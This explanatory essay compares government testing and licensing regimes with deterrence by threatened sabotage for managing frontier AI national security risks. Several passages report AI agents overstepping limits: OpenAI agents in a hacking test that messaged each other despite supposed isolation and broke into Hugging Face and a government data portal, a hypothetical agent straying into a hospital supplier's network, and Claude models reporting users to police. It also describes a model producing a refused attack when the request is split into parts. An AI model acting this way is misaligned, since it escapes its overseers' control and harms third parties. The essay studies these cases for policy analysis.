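# Government Institutions and Testing versus Deterrence in Managing AI National Security Risk

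## The risks and the two routes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments now treat these systems as a national security matter because a program that can write software and do research can also help someone break into a power grid or design a pathogen. States can manage the danger in two broad ways. On the institutional route, public bodies test, license and audit the systems developed under their jurisdiction. On the deterrence route, each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects a rival to sabotage the attempt.

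The best-known statement of the deterrence route is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper begins with three threats to national security that an advocate of testing could also recognize: rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape control.

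### Three kinds of risk

A rival state might gain a lead in AI large enough to dominate all other states, including those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. A state would reach it by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that a small lead might grow on its own, because better AI speeds up the building of still better AI and gives its owner an edge in other technologies. One imagined technology is a sensing system that locates a rival's nuclear submarines, which would leave that rival unsure of its ability to strike back. The concrete case so far is a proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks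 and colleagues expect that China would act against such a project before it was finished.

Whether AI can deliver a lead of this kind is disputed. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because no state can rehearse a disarming strike on a rival's whole arsenal and the defender can respond with decoys, random movement and control systems that aren't connected to any network. This is a good argument that a strategic monopoly is unlikely, but it does less to dispel the fear of one. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise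 predicts that the fear will grow as AI progresses, even if it remains uncertain whether such a monopoly is technically possible.

Terrorists and small hostile states don't need a lead in AI to be dangerous. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from an AI system could do far worse with a pathogen. They make a similar argument about cyberattacks, giving the example of a hacker who switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, which could cause power surges that burn out transformers. Replacing those transformers can take years. They think attackers have the advantage in both fields, because vaccines arrive late and infrastructure operators often leave old software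 unpatched for years. Fearon also worries more about individuals and small groups than about states here, but he notes that manufacturing and spreading an agent at scale poses problems that instructions alone don't solve.

Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside meaningful human direction and people cannot reliably stop it. An incident in July 2026 partly fits this definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and had lowered their guardrails for the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research counted around 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging over 70,000 messages in a week, according to The New Indian Express' *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reached private data.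 The case fits the first half of the definition better than the second, because the attack ended and OpenAI later restarted the training it had paused.

A graver version would come from intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. Nobody could safely try out the later stages in advance, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on testing.

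Recursion also links the risks. It is a shortcut to a strategic monopoly, so a state that fears losing a race has a reason to accept a higher chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

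### What the institutional route changes

The institutional route changes what developers may do and what a government knows. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares it to the familiar model of car safety, in which a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, the process would go roughly as follows. A developer reports that it is building a system above some level of capability. A public body tests the system or checks the developer's own tests. If the results are bad, the developer must add safeguards, delay release or stop, and auditors later check whether it complied.

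The counterpart of the crash test is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do specified harmful things, such as help with a bioweapon or complete a network attack. OpenAI's internal rules, for example, rate a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

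OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its model GPT-6 Astra against that standard. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing set of tasks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so the testers built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company strengthened its safeguards and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions.

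A capability test shows what a model can do under the conditions of the test. To study what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, testers use other methods, such as planting a forbidden shortcut and watching whether the model takes it. A regulator concerned about both misuse and loss of control needs both kinds of evidence.

The basic case for public involvement is that a developer should not be the only judge of its own product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions. Some forms of public oversight are much more binding than others. A licensing body can refuse permission, whereas the American executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive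 order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Even a strict licence applies only within its jurisdiction, so a rule that binds a laboratory in California does not directly constrain one in Beijing.

### What the deterrence route changes

The deterrence route starts from that gap and changes what a rival expects to happen if it races. Deterrence theory distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation so severe that the forbidden act is not worth it, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act look unlikely to succeed.

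Nuclear strategy is the standard example of punishment. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) dates the doctrine to the early 1960s, when much of the gap between the superpowers closed and neither could expect to win a nuclear war. Under MAD, effective missile defences make both sides less secure, because a state that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defences and so to stay vulnerable to each other.

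Hendrycks and colleagues extend this logic to AI under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Their counterpart to the ABM Treaty is an understanding that nobody will try to fortify giant data centres against attack. MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because sabotage would mostly prevent a state from benefiting from its project, and would punish the state only if the saboteur went on to threaten other assets. Such denial is more credible than nuclear retaliation because the saboteur need not invite its own destruction. But the sabotage has to work, which requires locating a particular building in time, whereas a nuclear threat can succeed without that.

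Mueller applies the same theory to the opposite problem, how to deter sabotage. His options include hardening AI facilities, hiding them and spreading them out. These measures would weaken MAIM, so a government has to decide whether it most wants to prevent sabotage or the act that MAIM is meant to deter.

Advocates hope that mutual restraint would become an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own, but it may not be one without sabotage. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth compares the AI contest to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect. The table illustrates this with invented scores. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

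| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end with 1 each. Now suppose that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4 if its rival disables its project. If A puts the chance of successful sabotage at *q*, racing alone is worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint only when *q* exceeds one half. To get *q*, A multiplies the chances that the rival notices the project in time, that it decides to act, and that the action works. If each is 80 percent, *q* is about 51 percent, which is barely enough to deter A. Different scores would move the cut-off, but A would still be deterred only if *q* were above it, and A's estimate of the chance of sabotage matters more than the true chance.

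Kluth thinks the game of chicken may be the better model. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and both crash if neither swerves. If the crash means extinction, each side would rather yield than collide, but would prefer that the other yield first.

A deterrent threat needs a red line, a stated or understood threshold that would bring a response if crossed. For MAIM, a natural candidate is the start of an intelligence recursion, although outsiders would find that much harder to see than a missile launch. The threat also needs some shared sense of proportion, which an escalation ladder provides by ranking hostile acts by severity so that each side can predict and limit the response. The example ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes on the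 same targets, and finally broader hostilities. If both governments know the ladder, neither should mistake sabotage of a training run for the start of a war.

The aim of all this is strategic stability, a condition in which no great power sees a gain in attacking first or rushing to arm. Diplomats use the phrase more loosely. Xi Jinping meant relations in general when he spoke in November 2026 of a relationship of "strategic stability" with the United States (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Stability in the narrower sense can also fail through error. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to produce a false intelligence finding about nuclear components on a Chinese ship, and that US forces prepared to intercept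 the vessel.

### Why the choice became pressing in autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September 2026 and released it with added protections two days later. OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided to release the model. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which the law firm Arnold & Porter classes as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House did not announce dates for the accord until 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, nearly four months after Astra's release.

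In the same weeks of September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites one reason from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, which is that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Such an intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had by then broken into an Australian government data portal. The scenario also connects two of the three risks, because one country's loss of control over its AI could look to the other like aggression.

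### Where the routes overlap and where they part

Few people in the debate want only one of the routes. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with nonproliferation, which depends on licences and inspectors. They reject the "hands-off" position, whose supporters oppose any government requirement on AI companies, including tests for weapons-related capabilities. Their reason is that the risks come from cults as well as superpowers, and a threat of sabotage does little against a cult, though it may restrain a superpower.

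Export controls and chip tracking serve both routes most directly. Under the scheme Hendrycks and colleagues propose, sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, officials would inspect the sites, and the chips could report their location by timing signals from several landmarks. A regulator can use these records to learn who can train a frontier system, and a state that relies on deterrence can use them to learn where a dangerous project could be. Export controls also keep the number of players small enough for that state's threats to be credible.

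The two routes are harder to reconcile on security against hacking. A government that makes its laboratories harder to penetrate keeps dangerous models away from terrorists, but also removes some of the access on which a rival's threat of sabotage depends. Anyone who wants both routes has to say how much protection is enough.

The disagreement between the routes comes down to four questions:

1. Would the prospect of sabotage stop a state that believes it is close to a decisive lead?
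2. Can a state find a rival's project and disable it before the project has done its work?
3. Do government tests and rules catch a dangerous system before it causes serious harm?
4. Does each route make the United States and China more likely to cooperate, or more likely to fight?

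## The case for institutions and testing

Advocates of the institutional route argue that the harm is likely to begin with a country's own developers. A company can release a model that helps a terrorist, or lose control of one during a test, without any foreign government being involved. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an American company's agents, and it could have happened even if China had no AI industry. To prevent another such attack, a government has to know what its own developers are building, and threatening to sabotage a foreign project doesn't give it that knowledge.

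Egan, Michaels and Withers make a detailed version of this argument in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the government has the duty to protect national security, but AI companies have most of the technical knowledge and little commercial reason to pay for preventing harms to everyone else.

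The large American developers have published safety rules for themselves, but nobody can enforce them, and they become harder to keep as models improve. A company that promises extra safeguards for models with dangerous biological knowledge gives up nothing until it has such a model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on what its AI systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about a year later, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

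Candour can also harm a company. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists when its prompt encouraged initiative. The company drew criticism for this, although later tests found that several leading models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. If every developer had to run the same tests and report the results, honesty would no longer put a company at a disadvantage.

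Some of the knowledge that testers need is secret. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, because a company cannot judge on its own whether a model's answers about nuclear technology are dangerous. Biology raises a similar problem. By 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. How much that matters depends on what else a would-be attacker lacks, which intelligence agencies are more likely to know than a software company is.

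Egan and colleagues also argue that testing the best American models helps against foreign threats, because it gives early warning of what criminals and rival states will soon have. Once a leading model can do something, cheaper and freely downloadable models, including foreign ones, can usually do it soon after. Many of the useful responses, such as strengthening the defences of power grids or expanding biodefence, lie outside AI and take a long time, so even a few months' notice helps.

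They are less convincing on history. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, and they expect a serious AI accident to provoke a similar backlash unless the public trusts the safeguards. But the backlash to Three Mile Island came even though nuclear power already had a strong federal safety regulator, the reactor's containment worked as designed, and nobody died.

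### One model through a full regime

A full regime has five parts: reporting and registration, testing, thresholds tied to duties, audits backed by penalties, and incident response. Suppose all five are in force and an invented company, Calder, is about to train a model called Heron.

Calder has to register with a public office before training starts. It reports how much computing power it will use, where the chips are, which tests it plans, and how it will protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Nobody yet knows what Heron will be able to do, so the rule for who must register has to use something measurable in advance, such as the cost of training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, uses a threshold of $100 million in computing as one of its two criteria. Heron costs $300 million. Early registration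 matters because companies use models themselves before they sell them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face began with a model that OpenAI had not released. An office that heard about models only at release might not have known that this one existed.

When Heron is nearly finished, Calder gives government testers one version with its safeguards and one without. The testers use the unprotected version to learn what a thief could get out of the model, and the protected version to learn how well the safeguards hold. Calder's staff already know that the unprotected Heron can write working attacks on a certain industrial controller. The government testers also know from intelligence reports that a hostile group is already inside the networks of several water companies that use this controller, and lacks only a way to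 take over the controller. This intelligence makes a moderately important finding urgent. The testers also find that the protected version refuses to write the attack when a user asks outright, but produces it in pieces when the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts. Real tests might miss either problem.

Nobody has to act on a bad test result unless a rule requires it. Heron's regulator has set three levels in advance. A model at the lowest level can go on sale. At the middle level, the developer must fix the weaknesses that the testers found, limit the dangerous functions to customers it has vetted, and pass a second test. At the top level, the developer may not release the model and must guard the weights as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs. Heron is at the middle level, so Calder spends five weeks training it to recognise split requests, while the government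 warns the controller's maker, which issues a patch. Without these levels, as the launch date approached, officials would have to argue about what the result meant with a company that knew far more about the model than they did.

Six months after release, an auditor checks whether Calder is still following the rules. An update has since enabled Heron to work unattended for longer, but Calder treated it as routine and skipped the retest. How seriously a company takes such a duty depends partly on the fine. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its 2025 transparency law, which places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could lose more revenue from a day's delay than it would pay for a violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up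 to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

In the ninth month, a customer's Heron agent strays from its task and gets into a hospital supplier's network. Calder reports this to a public body, which can order the company to slow the system down or switch it off, as the Department of Homeland Security could under the same bill. Investigators then work out why the agent strayed, and the testers add the case to their tests for the next model. The bill would give a company 15 days to report, but the Hugging Face agents exchanged their messages within a week, so a company could meet the deadline and still report an attack after it had ended. To prepare for such incidents, Egan and colleagues want agencies and AI companies to hold regular joint exercises. They point out that the national plan for cyber incidents went eight years without a substantive revision.

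### Two blueprints

The US State Department commissioned an early plan for such a regime from Gladstone AI, a small company that advises officials on AI risk. Gladstone published its action plan in early 2024, with a notice that it did not represent the government's views. The plan had five lines of effort:

1. Put interim safeguards in place while Congress worked on a law.
2. Build up the government's own ability to prepare for and respond to AI dangers.
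3. Spend more on technical safety research and standards.
4. Create a regulatory agency and a system of legal liability.
5. Write the safeguards into international law and secure the supply chain for AI chips.

The new agency was the most controversial part of the proposal. It would license model training above set levels of computing power and could forbid the largest training runs.

Congress never created the agency. President Biden had already issued an executive order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The government kept a body that tests models, but it dates from November 2023, so Gladstone's plan had little influence on its creation. The body, which is part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation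 (CAISI) in June 2025.

Egan and colleagues wrote for an administration that disliked regulation, and their plan has the government learn about AI risks first and use compulsion only if needed. They want CAISI to lead the federal government's work on these risks with a budget of $59.2 million a year, up from between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. The newsletter Superintelligence reports later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

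Under such agreements the government depends on what companies choose to tell it, so the plan would also protect employees who report problems. Existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and a dangerous model may be legal. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that their contracts required staff to tell the company about any contact with regulators. After a public backlash, OpenAI released former employees from these contracts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone who reports a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger from AI, but it had not moved past committee when the CNAS report came out.

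If voluntary reporting fails, Egan and colleagues want officials to have a plan ready for compulsory reporting and testing. One possible legal basis is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 705 supported 17 industry assessments between 2018 and 2024, but the act's main powers had lapsed by November 2025 and would need renewal. Planning ahead matters because an ordinary federal rule can take two to three years, and AI models are improving quickly. In the 180 days between Trump's first AI order and the action plan it called for, the length of the software tasks they could complete nearly tripled.

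The two plans differ on how much evidence a government needs before it imposes restrictions. Gladstone would have limited computing power before anyone knew what the next models could do. Egan and colleagues object to restrictions based on speculation, and they cite the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. They argue that the United States would have missed important breakthroughs if governments had agreed to the pause. But they accept that some mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has put the weights online. They therefore propose preparing emergency measures now and using them when the evidence arrives.

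That answer depends on knowing when the voluntary system has failed, and the plan does not say what would count as failure. Failure may also be hard to detect, because Congress might not find out if a developer quietly stopped cooperating. The government finished its framework for testing new models by the beginning of August 2026 but has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and companies do not have to say whether they took part.

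### What the rules require in December 2026

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than many press accounts suggest. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with pathogens could therefore fall outside the order. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they first release it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Under the order's terms, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

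This arrangement departs from the CNAS plan by giving the NSA the final say on which models count and making CAISI's parent agency only one of several bodies that officials consult. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but CAISI's remit also includes chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more kinds of danger but has no more legal force. Its signatories, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists these as monitoring of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; an internal team that checks that the monitoring works; an outside auditor that assesses the same controls; and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. There is no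 common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which leaves room for binding rules later.

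American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Neither law sets up government testing before release.

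The European Union has gone furthest in combining scrutiny with enforcement. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal and impose fines. In 2025 most of the large American developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter.

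Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than CAISI and a good record of access to new models, but it cannot compel a company to provide one. China's binding rules require a security assessment before many public chatbots can launch. These assessments have focused on political and other prohibited content, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

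| Measure | Who it covers | Binding? | What is tested or reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers of models the NSA designates | No | Cyber capability, with government access for up to 30 days | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatory companies | No | The company's own controls, checked by an auditor it works with | None |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Yes | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
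| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes, from January 2027 | Published safety protocols and incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Yes | The developer's own evaluations, plus Commission evaluations if needed | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
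| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | No | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the public | Yes | Security assessment and registration, mainly concerned with content | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension |

In the United States, the bodies with access to secret information about threats cannot compel anyone, and the states that can impose fines must mostly rely on companies' own reports. The largest gap in American law is therefore in the second and third steps of Heron's story, which are government testing and the duties that follow from the results.

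Several bills in Congress would fill part of this gap. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to the regime that Calder faced. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how it would work. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, along with information on its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from agency delays, but if the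 NSA had too few testers to finish on time, models could be released without a completed review.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. It would apply to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the year before, and it would count only incidents outside structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On a plain reading, the bill would not have covered that breach, because it began inside a test with an unreleased model.

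Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds. The roundup also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on AI oversight, to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, but the new one would displace only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

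Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in early December there was still no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill, or on whether federal law should override the states. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. His new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

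### Do regulators know enough?

Critics of mandatory testing doubt that officials can judge systems that their own makers don't fully understand. The gap between government and industry pay gives them a strong argument. In its 2025 budget request, the Commerce Department's standards agency listed a salary of $164,000 for its best-paid AI evaluation post, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for a role on its evaluation team. People who can design a good test can often help train a model too, and that work pays even better. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* goes further, arguing that nobody, in government or outside it, can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the June framework mainly gives the government time to prepare for what is coming.

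Supporters reply that public testers need to know things the companies do not, but need not know more overall. Calder understood Heron better than the government did, but did not know about the intruders in the water companies. Gottheimer similarly says that private testing firms lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. There is some evidence that public testers can help even on technical questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI and the British institute had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

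More money would help, and the sums are small compared with private investment. Egan and colleagues want $59.2 million for CAISI, about one dollar for every $1,800 that private investors put into American AI in 2024. Britain planned to give its institute $88 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A bigger budget does not by itself raise what a civil servant can earn, though, and Egan and colleagues also suggest using federally funded research centres, which can see sensitive government data but hire their own staff. The objection is a good reason not to impose mandatory reviews on an agency too small to carry them out, but a weaker reason to leave the agency small.

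### Would the companies write the rules?

The other common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. AI companies have already had a large influence on the rules. An earlier draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. It also directs officials to design the testing framework with developers. Under the accord, the companies will meet among themselves to set standards for their own audits.

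Advocates of binding rules can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. An agency that tests voluntarily submitted models has to keep the companies happy or lose access, and Egan and colleagues say that CAISI's success depends on good relations with developers. A legal right to test would make the agency less dependent on their goodwill. Publishing the testing standard would also help, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret standard is too lenient. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

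Large companies may be tempted to support burdensome binding rules, since they can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. Egan and colleagues report that more than half of the European technology companies and investors in a 2024 survey thought EU rules on data and AI had made it harder to start and expand companies. High thresholds reduce this problem. A start-up does not spend $100 million on one training run, so a rule that began at that level would not apply to it.

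The history of American aviation suggests that government control over who can compete is more dangerous than safety regulation. Early airline leaders wanted federal safety rules because these would make the public more willing to fly, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created in 1958, gained a good reputation for enforcing them. A separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled routes, fares and market entry, which stifled competition and kept prices high. Congress voted in 1978 to abolish the board and left the safety regulator in place. A licence to train a model, as Gladstone proposed, somewhat resembles the board's control over routes, because officials would decide which companies could compete at the frontier. A published safety test that every large developer had to pass would give officials less room to favour particular companies.

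## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the invented story of Calder and Heron, the regulator could make a domestic company fix its model, but it had no power over a similar model in a foreign government's data centre. If the foreign model gave its owner a decisive lead, good rules at home would offer little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power facing this threat would disable the foreign project before it was completed. Since every great power can foresee this, they argue, none should expect to reach superintelligence alone.

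### The argument in five steps

The case they made in March 2025 comes down to five claims:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could threaten the survival of every rival.
2. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would also threaten every rival's survival.
3. Rivals have the means to disable such a project before it is complete.
4. Each state will therefore expect sabotage if it makes a bid for superintelligence, and will hold back.
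5. Governments should leave their AI projects open to sabotage and agree on ways to limit the damage, so that the standoff lasts.

The first three claims describe the world, and the fourth predicts how states will behave in it. Only the fifth recommends a policy.

A rival that accepts the first two claims cannot hope for a good outcome from someone else's project. If the builder keeps control, it can dictate terms, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including the builder's allies. Promises wouldn't help much, because a state strong enough to dominate all others would also be strong enough to break its word. Hendrycks answered his critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia.

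The claim that states have the means to sabotage AI projects rests on the current state of frontier AI. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They also say that most laboratories have weak security, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping advanced AI development much earlier, responds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it.

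In an early critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting sabotage or recommending it. The difference matters because a government could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. If China is likely to attack American data centres, an obvious response is to protect them. Leaving them exposed makes sense only if the resulting standoff is safer than the alternatives, which requires a separate argument.

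Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. In a March 2025 podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China was paying attention to the idea yet. He also described the standoff as temporary. States would keep competing in robotics, chips and drones, and might build superintelligence much later under conditions their rivals could accept, such as a multilateral project or a clear agreement to share the benefits.

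### Why not race, pause or stand aside?

Hendrycks and colleagues favor deterrence partly because they reject the other strategies proposed at the time. One is the hands-off position, whose supporters oppose required tests and want American companies to sell AI chips to anyone who can pay and to keep publishing the weights of advanced models. These supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is wrong for biology and power grids. If so, the hands-off policy would give a cult the same tools as a vaccine laboratory, with no way to take them back.

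Under a voluntary moratorium, states would stop AI development when tests reveal a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. But armed forces want this ability, so results that alarm safety officials may please military leaders, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. OpenAI paused some of its training for a few weeks in 2026, but one company's pause is weak evidence that a rival state would do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja do not object to a halt in itself, but they think wary rivals would agree to one only if each could detect violations and stop them. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to enforce the agreement.

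The monopoly strategy is the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Hendrycks doubts that it could stay secret, because a huge data centre in the desert would be visible to satellites and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Many of those researchers are Chinese citizens, so excluding them would slow the project. He also thinks the American lead over China has become too small to count on.

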